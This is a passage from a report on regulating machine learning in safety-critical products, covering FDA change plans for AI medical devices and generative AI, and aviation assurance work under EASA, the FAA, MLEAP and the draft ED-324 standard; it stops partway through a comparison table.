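The number of authorised AI devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS* puts the total at more than 1,500 by June 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, quotes a figure of about 1,450 that the Congressional Research Service gave that month.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found change plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 plans were for radiology devices.

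These counts are hard to reconcile because together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers may have compiled their lists of devices differently. By either count, at least five in six devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what information was publicly available about each of the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90%, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Some of the missing information may be in the plans themselves, because makers can withhold trade secrets from the public documents. But hospitals have to rely on those documents to learn how their software may change.

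Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers not yet identified. Inexperience does not seem to explain it, since companies with varying experience had obtained plans. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that some companies are waiting for evidence that plans save time. A plan also takes work before the first sale, and this work is useful only if the maker correctly predicts what it will want to change. Freyer and colleagues note that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict this.

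### Weak evidence and undetected drift

A plan that requires each update to perform as well as the authorised version is only as good as the evidence for that version. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public records of 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, 96.7% of them cleared through the 510(k) route. Only 53% of the records gave any details of a study, and six of the studies were randomised trials. Fewer than 5% of the records described the patients' demographics.

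Among the records that gave a sample size, the median was 300, the same as in the Fibresolve test. A sample of this size can leave considerable uncertainty. Fibresolve's updated version detected 44.6% of cases, with a confidence interval of 34.4% to 55.3%.

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that equivalence can hide weak evidence. A maker may compare its device with a predicate that itself relied on an older predicate, so a device can reach the market without a trial showing that it helps patients. A *PLOS Digital Health* analysis of 1,357 AI devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

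The public records may understate the evidence, because the FDA sees more than it publishes. A tool that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays also arguably needs less proof than one that chooses a treatment. Section 515C closes one possible loophole. A company that uses a device with a change plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application. These replies have some merit, but none is evidence that patients do better with the devices.

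The other main objection is that nobody may notice when an authorised device gets worse. Suppose the original feeding-tube program gradually goes from catching 80% of misplaced tubes to catching 70%, so that it misses 300 out of every 1,000 instead of 200. A radiologist who finds one of the extra hundred cannot tell it apart from the expected misses. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this kind of decline, because gradual degradation is not a reportable event.

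A change plan lets the maker repair such a program quickly, provided somebody has noticed the problem. In its guidance, the FDA recommends, but does not require, that makers explain how they will monitor performance, respond to unexpected problems and, if necessary, return to an earlier version. These recommendations apply only to devices with change plans, which are a minority.

The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better information from hospitals. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, FDA official Paulsen (2024) quoted an article by FDA authors saying that AI performance should be monitored where people use it. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA noted in 2025 that makers mainly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in everyday use.

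### Generative AI

Monitoring matters even more for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). The agency stresses on its page for the paper that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

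Digital Health Insights quotes the paper's reason for considering a new approach, which is that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. The feeding-tube program outputs yes or no, so a tester can count its mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count when a program writes a report on the same X-ray, because it could word the report correctly in thousands of ways and leave out something important in thousands more.

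The FDA is considering tests of competence modelled partly on the training and licensing of doctors. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that a maker would first test its software on benchmarks, which are reusable sets of questions or cases, and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. In a "shadow deployment", for example, the software would process real cases without affecting care, and clinicians could compare its answers with their own. The amount of evidence needed would depend on how much the software does by itself and how serious a mistake would be, much as assurance levels depend on the effect of a failure.

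Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should define acceptable performance when outputs vary. If the maker uses another language model to judge the answers, someone also has to test the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for such judges. It proposes that the maker also obtain an independent clinical evaluation whenever an AI judge has helped select an update.

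Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company. The supplier may update that model at a time the device maker did not choose, and a change plan is of limited use for updates the device maker cannot foresee or control. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. The agency has asked what contracts or technical controls could help makers detect and respond to a supplier's update. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to cite.

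The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The case for it would be stronger if monitoring of existing AI devices were better.

The FDA is already trying a similar approach in a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. Some generative features fall outside the agency's review. In 2024, Dexcom added one that gives wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said it did not need to apply.

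The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with competing views on how to regulate these devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency took more than five years to get from its 2019 paper on changes to AI devices to final guidance.

### Planned changes in Europe

In the European Union, a significant update to an AI device may require a new conformity assessment, a review of whether the device meets the law. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell static models there. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for changes the maker defined in advance and documented during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how precisely the maker must define them.

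Even with this exception, AI devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to that regulation, but the proposal was still going through the legislative process in August 2026. Legislators have postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, until August 2028. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document to help authorities write rules on change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

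Freyer and colleagues welcome the European proposal but say it does not accommodate models that keep learning, or AI agents that consult databases such as PubMed, the index of medical research. Such an agent could give a patient different advice after new studies appear, even if its model's weights are locked.

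## 2020–2024: aviation's guidance for assuring neural networks

The FDA judges a diagnostic network largely by its results on test cases. Aviation authorities cannot rely on results to the same extent, because the failure rates they allow are too low to measure, so they also examine how engineers built the software. The standard they use for this, DO-178C, never mentions neural networks, but developers soon have difficulty applying it to them.

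### Where DO-178C and neural networks part ways

Under DO-178C, developers refine the requirements until they are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. For a system that finds a runway in a camera image, engineers can write the top-level requirement, such as "locate the runway from three miles away in daylight", but not the detailed rules for which patterns of pixels make up a runway. The network has to learn those from example images. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work in the aircraft industry, lists this among the main obstacles for the industry.

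Developers also cannot trace the requirements to individual weights. An engineer asked why one weight is 0.37 can say only that the training algorithm produced that value. Storing the weights in a separate data file does not help, because DO-178C requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider this verification impossible for a large network.

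A tiny network shows why structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, reveals so little. Suppose the network has to calculate the altitude difference between two aircraft, in thousands of feet. Unit 1 subtracts altitude b from altitude a, unit 2 subtracts a from b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network should then add the two results, but because training has gone wrong, it first multiplies unit 2's result by 5.

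| Altitudes a and b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Network's answer | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

A single test with the altitudes 3 and 1 gives the right answer and achieves 100% coverage. It runs every line of the program. Apart from the loops, which every run starts and finishes, the code contains only one decision, whether a unit's result is negative. The result is negative for unit 2 but not for unit 1, so the test takes both branches. It also satisfies the level A rule on decisions with several conditions, because this decision has only one. But when the aircraft swap altitudes, the network outputs a gap of 10,000 feet instead of 2,000.

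A programmer solving the same problem by hand might have written one branch for "a is higher" and another for "b is higher", and full coverage would then have required testing both. Coverage works for ordinary software because the branches usually correspond to cases somebody thought about. In a network, the weights separate the cases, and the same code runs for all of them.

Researchers have tried counting the units that a test activates instead of the lines of code it runs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that 25 randomly chosen images activated nearly all the units of a network that reads handwritten digits, but failed to reveal several kinds of wrong behaviour. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes stricter criteria modelled on the level A rule. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) doubts that such criteria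 bring much direct benefit, because nobody can dictate what an individual unit means. It recommends that tests cover the range of situations the system will meet, an idea that later appeared in European guidance.

The mismatch is much less serious at level D, where a failure would only slightly reduce safety margins. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest training the network before software development begins and treating the finished model as low-level requirements, which a programmer then turns into code. DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply at level D, so the developer can meet the remaining objectives by testing against ordinary written requirements. At level C and above, the developer must also provide the evidence on low-level requirements and structural coverage that level D does not require.

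### The statement of concerns and the Daedalean studies

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, which had published the 2003 guide to object-oriented software, also documented these problems early. SAE International, a US standards body, and EUROCAE then formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. The committee began by reviewing the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both in aircraft and on the ground. It published the review on 30 April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*.

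According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement concluded that traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. The committee therefore planned to supplement those methods rather than discard them. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the statement lacked detail on individual objectives, which made it less useful to a company with a product to certify. The committee's draft standard, ED-324, came later.

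EASA had already started work with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based flight software. Their first study, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a visual landing guidance system. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. Daedalean hoped to bring the first avionics based on machine learning to market, so EASA was designing the assurance process with a company that expected to use it. The FAA ran its own project with Daedalean, partly to see whether the same process would satisfy the agency's intent, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023).

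EASA turned the results into a concept paper in December 2021, which covered systems that assist a person. The March 2024 version, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, added systems that can act by themselves while a person oversees them and can override them. Neither version is binding, but EASA can apply their objectives to a particular aircraft through a certification review item.

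The concept paper introduces learning assurance, which is planned work to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs it has not seen before (generalisation) and keep working in difficult conditions (robustness).

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and Daedalean put a second V inside it for data and training, making a W. A network that finds runways in camera images can serve as an example.

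The developers begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. They set a range for each parameter, such as distance, daylight, visibility or blur from the camera's vibration. One range may depend on another. For example, the network may have to work at three miles in clear air but only at one mile in haze. Experts review the ranges, and the system has to monitor during flight whether it is still within them.

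The domain determines what data the developers need. They write requirements for the source of the images, their coverage of the domain, and the accuracy of the images and labels. They then divide the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no images with the other sets and should ideally consist of real images. Developers may add artificial images where real ones are hard to get.

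EASA suggests checking coverage by dividing each of the domain's parameters into ranges, which splits the domain into boxes, and counting the images in each box. Five parameters with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes, but ten parameters give ten billion, most of which will be empty however many images the company collects.

Before training, the developers record the type of network, the training algorithm and the performance they expect. They train several candidates, compare them on the validation set and choose one. They also have to show that a different random starting point or a few changed training images would not produce a very different network. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service, which rules out a controller like the one NASA flew on the F-15.

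The developers then run the chosen network on the test set. They check whether small disturbances, such as sensor noise, change its answers, and how well it handles snow, fog and images designed to fool it. If it fails and they retrain it, they may need a new test set, for the same reason that a maker of medical software cannot keep testing new versions on the same X-rays.

Developers also need some idea of why the network gives its answers. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network from the second study that was trained to detect aircraft and mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The helicopter in its training pictures had a rotor pylon shaped much like a cone. A test set without traffic cones would not have revealed the problem.

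Next, the developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually less powerful than the one they used for training. They might round the weights to save memory. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the computer can store 255 evenly spaced values, rounding changes each of the network's many thousands of weights by up to 0.004. Any conversion that affects the network's behaviour has to go back through the learning stages, so that the tests apply to the altered network. The developers then repeat the performance test on the converted network.

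The code that runs the network still has to follow DO-178C. But networks often run on graphics processors, whose parts can delay one another in complex ways. EASA says that existing guidance on developing aircraft hardware does not account for such features, and that these chips will need specific guidance.

Finally, the developers independently verify the verification, checking that they defined the domain correctly, that the test set covers it and that they completed all the other checks. EASA expects the evaluation to cover every pair of parameters. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give 45 pairs and 4,500 combinations, far fewer than the ten billion boxes formed by combining all ten parameters, and each image covers 45 combinations at once. A fault that appears only with low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach could still go undetected, because it depends on three parameters.

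### How many test images a bound requires

Objective LM-04 requires the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is the most that the network's error rate in service can differ from the rate measured during development, at a stated level of confidence.

A classical bound, which EASA gives as an example, uses the training data. With N training examples, the difference is smaller than

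√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of this type could fit whatever labels somebody gave them. Larger networks generally have a larger d. If d is 100,000 and the developers have a million training images, the bound is about 0.55. A network with a 1% error rate in training could therefore be wrong more than half the time in service without contradicting the bound. To bring it down to 0.01, the developers would need about 12 billion images. EASA concedes that for large models such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

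A bound from the test set does not depend on the size of the network, provided that the developers fix the network before they use the test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate on n independent images differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the developers accept a risk δ of being wrong, they need

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) images.

For 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001 and ln(2/δ) is about 7.6. To get within 0.01 of the true rate, the developers need 7.6/0.0002, or about 38,000 images. If the network gets 2% of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. To get within 0.0001, they need about 380 million images, because making the estimate a hundred times more precise takes 10,000 times as many. A company that collected one image from each of 1,000 landings a day would need just over a month to collect 38,000 and about 1,040 years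 to collect 380 million.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it requires more test images than necessary when errors are very rare. By the formula used earlier for flight hours, about 69,000 images without an error would show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. But a network that reads camera images will probably make at least one mistake in that many. Combining successive images can make the whole system more reliable than the network is on a single image, but it helps much less if the same glare affects them all.

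### Independent and representative samples

A camera that takes ten images a second would produce 38,000 in about an hour, but they would not be independent samples. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA talk on the first draft of the concept paper, Brat said that neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the network is tested on images almost the same as those it was trained on, and its measured accuracy is far too high. Brat's colleagues put whole blocks of video into one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. Even then, a hundred images from one approach share the same weather, runway and camera, so they may count as little more than one independent sample in the formula.

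The sample also has to be representative, meaning that conditions occur in it about as often as they will in service. Suppose the network gets 1% of images wrong in clear air and 10% wrong in haze. If 5% of the test images show haze, the measured error rate is about 1.5%. If the aircraft flies somewhere with haze 30% of the time, the rate rises to 3.7%. The difference between the measured rate and the rate in service is more than twice the promised 0.01, although the developers tested 38,000 independent images and calculated correctly.

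Brat thought it reasonable to assume matching conditions for some uses, such as predicting flight paths from large amounts of similar flight data, but not for recognising runways. Brat's group instead made test sets that differed more and more from the training data, to find out how much difference a network could tolerate. This helps set the limits of the operational design domain but doesn't produce the kind of bound LM-04 calls for.

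Mathematical proof can reduce the number of test samples needed. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) notes that a useful bound often requires an impractical number of test points, even for small problems. It combines tests with proofs about the regions around the test points. In an ideal case, a proof might show that the network makes no errors in a region that accounts for 90% of the inputs it will receive. The developers would then need to know the error rate in the other 10% only to within 0.1, which takes about 380 samples instead of 38,000. But they would have to know how often inputs fall in the proven region, and proofs for camera images rarely cover so much.

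### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its most difficult objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU funding. They tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, the detection of damage to aircraft, and the ACAS Xu networks. The MLEAP Consortium published its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, in May 2024.

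| What the developer has to show | What worked | What was still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds on generalisation | Precise bounds for moderately sized networks | Conclusive bounds for deep networks |
| Complete and representative data | Tools that give partial indications to an expert | A tool that measures either property directly |
| Stability and robustness | Proofs for the surroundings of individual inputs | Proofs for the whole domain, except in systems with few inputs |

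The result for generalisation is awkward because images and speech are handled by deep networks, which have many layers. The MLEAP Consortium also found that some measures meant to predict generalisation gave better scores to networks that generalised worse. It recommended supplementing the bounds with simulation, statistical tests and analysis of the errors. The type of error matters because a damage detector with 95% accuracy may be acceptable if the 5% it gets wrong are faint scratches, but not if they are lightning strikes.

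To judge whether data are complete, developers would have to know everything that can happen in service and how often. The consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified over 15 factors that affect this judgment, but no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. The tools still helped experts structure their assessment. They worked reasonably well for systems that sort things into categories but much less well for speech transcription. Covering rare cases also conflicts with matching how often they occur, because developers have to over-represent them for the network to learn them.

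A robustness proof might show that the network still finds the runway in a given image if every pixel becomes up to 1% brighter. The proof would not apply to other images. Numalis sells software for such proofs, so it had little reason to exaggerate their limits.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has made some objectives easier to meet without solving the problem for deep networks. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) dealt with the early steps of the process. They point out that EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools or processes for meeting them. They devised a table format for describing the operational design domain and a sequence of steps for deriving it from how people will use the system. They tried this method on a collision-avoidance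 system that uses neural networks to compress its tables, and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier studies had. The framework addresses seven of EASA's objectives, but Werner and colleagues say it is not enough for a complete safety argument.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an alternative to statistical bounds for the same kind of system. The developers compare the network with the original table at every entry and store a correction wherever the two disagree. The combined system then always gives the table's answer at those points, so there is no generalisation gap left to estimate there. This is stronger evidence than any sample could provide. But the method requires a table that already contains the right answers, and nobody has one for every image a camera might take. It also doesn't show how the system behaves between the entries.

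*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report for the FAA published in June 2026, reviews verification methods and run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the network as it operates and a safer function can take over. It concludes that assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances before machine learning can safely enter safety-critical systems. The research ended in September 2024, so the report is better evidence of the state of the field then than in 2026, although the two other papers do not contradict it.

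### Good practice and the strictest levels

A critic could accept EASA's objectives as good practice but deny that meeting them makes a network safe enough for a level A function. Most of the objectives require the developer to define, document or evaluate something, and EASA generally lets the applicant set the acceptable levels for measures such as robustness. Objective LM-04 does require a number, but the numbers available for deep networks fall far short of one failure in a billion hours.

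DO-178C has a similar weakness, since nobody has shown by experiment that following it produces software that reliable. But reviewers can read ordinary code and check it against detailed requirements. For a neural network, the data and test results have to replace that review, and MLEAP found that developers could not fully measure whether the data were good enough.

EASA says that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels are not yet available, so it will initially accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. If a network learns from unlabelled data, for which bounds are even harder to obtain, the highest level EASA will accept is D. Designers can sometimes give a part a lower level because other parts would catch its errors, but EASA does not allow this inside a machine-learning component. Where developers cannot explain a network well enough, they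 may have to add other safeguards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also wants to start with less critical uses, such as advice that a pilot can ignore.

EASA plans to reconsider its limits as it gains experience. Flights with networks at level C could show what kinds of mistakes the networks make and whether the monitors catch them, but it would still take billions of flight hours to show that a network is reliable enough for level A.

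## 2024–2026: first aviation approvals and draft rules for machine learning

EASA wants experience with less critical networks before it considers any at level A or B, but nobody can gain that experience until an authority approves the first of those less critical networks. The FAA works on individual products and plans to write general guidance from what it learns, while EASA writes the general guidance first and uses special conditions for applicants who cannot wait.

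### Learned and learning AI

In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that the FAA give the industry clear direction on AI. The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in service, from "learning" AI, which does.

Engineers can examine the exact version of a learned system that will fly. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for such systems. But it considers the accepted guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, because developers cannot trace requirements through a trained network as that guidance calls for.

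Nobody can examine every version of a learning system in advance, so its developer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA thinks this may require new regulations, perhaps with constant monitoring or repeated certification. It gave such systems a low priority and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years. NASA's F-15 controller would count as a learning system.

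For certification, the distinction matters more than whether engineers call something AI. The roadmap cites ACAS X as a product of machine learning, although the developers of ACAS X computed its table by dynamic programming. Either way, the table is fixed before flight, so an assessor can examine it.

The FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function and the code that runs it as ordinary software. With NASA, the agency has also explored arguing that a product is safe by showing three things: engineers have described the right behaviour, the product behaves as described, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers the third the largest challenge for AI. For example, the developers of the network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter had not asked for that behaviour and would not have thought to test for it.

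The roadmap also tells engineers to treat AI as a tool, not a person. Under this principle, a program can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because responsibility for its behaviour stays with the designer.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser

The best cruising altitude for an airliner changes during a flight as the plane burns fuel and meets different winds. Collins Aerospace, the avionics maker, developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins trained a small neural network to do it instead.

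*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins telling a business aviation conference, "We started small." Ford said the goal was to test the certification path itself, which took more than a year of work with the FAA. The company was not trying to offer pilots anything new.

Collins and the FAA chose a level D function. If the network recommends 35,000 feet when 37,000 would be better, the airplane burns more fuel, but the pilot can ignore the advice. Level D also avoids the DO-178C objectives that fit networks worst, so researchers had already argued that a developer could satisfy the existing standard at this level. But *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk that presented one such method, acknowledged that authorities recognised no means of compliance for machine learning, even at low criticality.

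Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence. Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function

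The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only one part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how demanding the tests were.

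Recommended Cruise Level was probably an easy case for another reason. When a conventional algorithm already gives the right answer, developers can use it to produce as many test cases as they like. If the slow algorithm takes one second per case, a thousand computers could produce 380 million cases in under five days, enough to measure an error rate to within 0.0001. In the earlier example, collecting that many runway images would take about 1,040 years. The simulated cases would still have to resemble real flights.

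The issue paper settles what Collins has to show, but neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the function has entered service. The project is therefore evidence that a company and the FAA can agree on how to certify a simple network, but it has not yet produced the operating experience that both authorities say they need.

### EASA's missing approvals and first proposed rules

In its 2020 roadmap, EASA expected the first approvals of systems that assist people by 2025 and autonomous commercial air transport by 2035, according to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024). By 2023, EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied for approval, with the first formal approvals expected by the end of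 the year.

There is no public sign that EASA granted any such approvals. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI without mentioning an approval. It described assistance to aircrew as something the industry was exploring. EASA may have approved a system without publicity, but it was presenting its approach to other authorities and would have had good reason to mention a success.

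EASA has made more progress on general rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules on AI take those requirements into account. This lets EASA fit them into its existing certification process, so manufacturers do not have to go through a separate one.

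NPA 2025-07 covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist a person (Level 1) or act under a person's oversight (Level 2), the same systems that EASA's 2024 concept paper covers. These AI levels differ from assurance levels A to E. The proposal includes supervised learning, in which people label the training examples with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they do not, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

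EASA had announced a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared either. It is meant to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference cover pilots, air traffic controllers, drones, aerodromes and ground handling. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gave the end of 2027 as the date for the whole rulemaking task.

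Some piland manufacturer groups have reacted in opposite ways. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. Applied strictly, that objection would exclude most deep networks, however well they performed. The US manufacturers' group AIA wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the whole system and by the same risk-based principles as other technology. AIA's position fits the existing certification rules better, but those rules also depend on reviewers being able to follow how critical software works, which is close to what the pilots want.

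### Reinforcement learning and systems without a pilot's oversight

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA's Level 3).

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Such a program is harder to test than a network trained on labelled examples. If a network has been trained to locate the runway, a tester can count how often it gets the position wrong. But a program that has learned to fly an approach makes thousands of small adjustments, and many different sequences of them would be acceptable, so the tester has to judge the whole flight, including situations created by the program's earlier choices.

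Symbolic AI uses rules and logic that people can read, like the expert systems in IEC 61508's clause on fault correction. Engineers can trace such rules to requirements, so DO-178C probably suits symbolic AI better than neural networks.

Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA said the user might be in a remote location or not present at all. Recommended Cruise Level was acceptable at level D because a pilot can ignore bad advice, but in those cases that argument no longer applies. Guidance for Level 3 was originally due by the end of 2025, so even the proposed version came about five months late.

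### The machine-learning constituent

EASA and the FAA need an industry standard for machine learning that they can accept as a means of compliance, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

Its central idea is the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines this as one or more trained models together with the data processing needed to run them. For a system that finds runways, the constituent might include the code that shrinks the camera image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a position. Developers apply learning assurance to the constituent as a whole, and use the existing standards for the system around it and for the software and hardware inside it.

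This arrangement deals with a problem that neither set of existing standards handles well. Suppose the network finds the runway in 98% of test images on the developer's computer. A programmer then writes code that shrinks the images slightly differently, and the figure falls to 94%. The network and the code may each meet their own requirements. The developer can detect the loss only by testing them together and comparing the result with the original model's.

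The first issue applies only to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives level A or B. The committee wanted to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee's members have not agreed on any guidance for those two levels. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

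Even this limited standard has proved difficult to finish. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. But in late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The worked examples meant to show companies how to apply it had been delayed by about a year, to June 2027.

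### Judging the network or the process

Both authorities take part in the committee, but each has reservations about the draft. EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support the rules required by the AI Act. It also wants the standard to keep covering ground systems such as air traffic management, and to draw on experience from a wide range of projects.

The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the network they deliver. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them.

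| Characteristic | Question for a network that recommends cruising altitudes |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely do its answers match those in the data used to develop it? |
| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its operational design domain, and outside it? |
| Expected error | How far off will it typically be on new flights? |
| Confidence | How sure can the developer be of its answers, as a statistical measure? |
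| Sensitivity | How much does the recommended altitude change if the wind reading changes slightly? |
| Completeness of data | Do the data cover every combination of weight, wind and temperature that counts as valid? |

This is an unusual position for an authority that accepts DO-178C, which relies heavily on the development process. But the standard relies on process because testing cannot show very low failure rates, and this is much less of a problem at the lower levels. If a network's mistakes could cause only minor failures, the allowed rate is about one in 1,000 flight hours, and 3,000 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the network meets it. For major failures, at level C, the test would take 300,000 hours, which a hundred copies running continuously could complete in about four months. Level B would take 30 million hours and level A three billion.

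These figures hold only if the test conditions match those in service and nothing else in the system can cause the same failure. Still, they suggest the FAA's approach is reasonable for the systems ED-324 will cover at first. They also make the level C limit easier to defend, since above it the authorities would have to rely on a development process that has no track record yet.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the committee's presentation describes its approach as performance-based and EASA's concept paper also requires measured performance on separate test data. But a company that sells on both sides of the Atlantic could have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network.

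### Early experience or common rules

| | FAA | EASA |
| --- | --- | --- |
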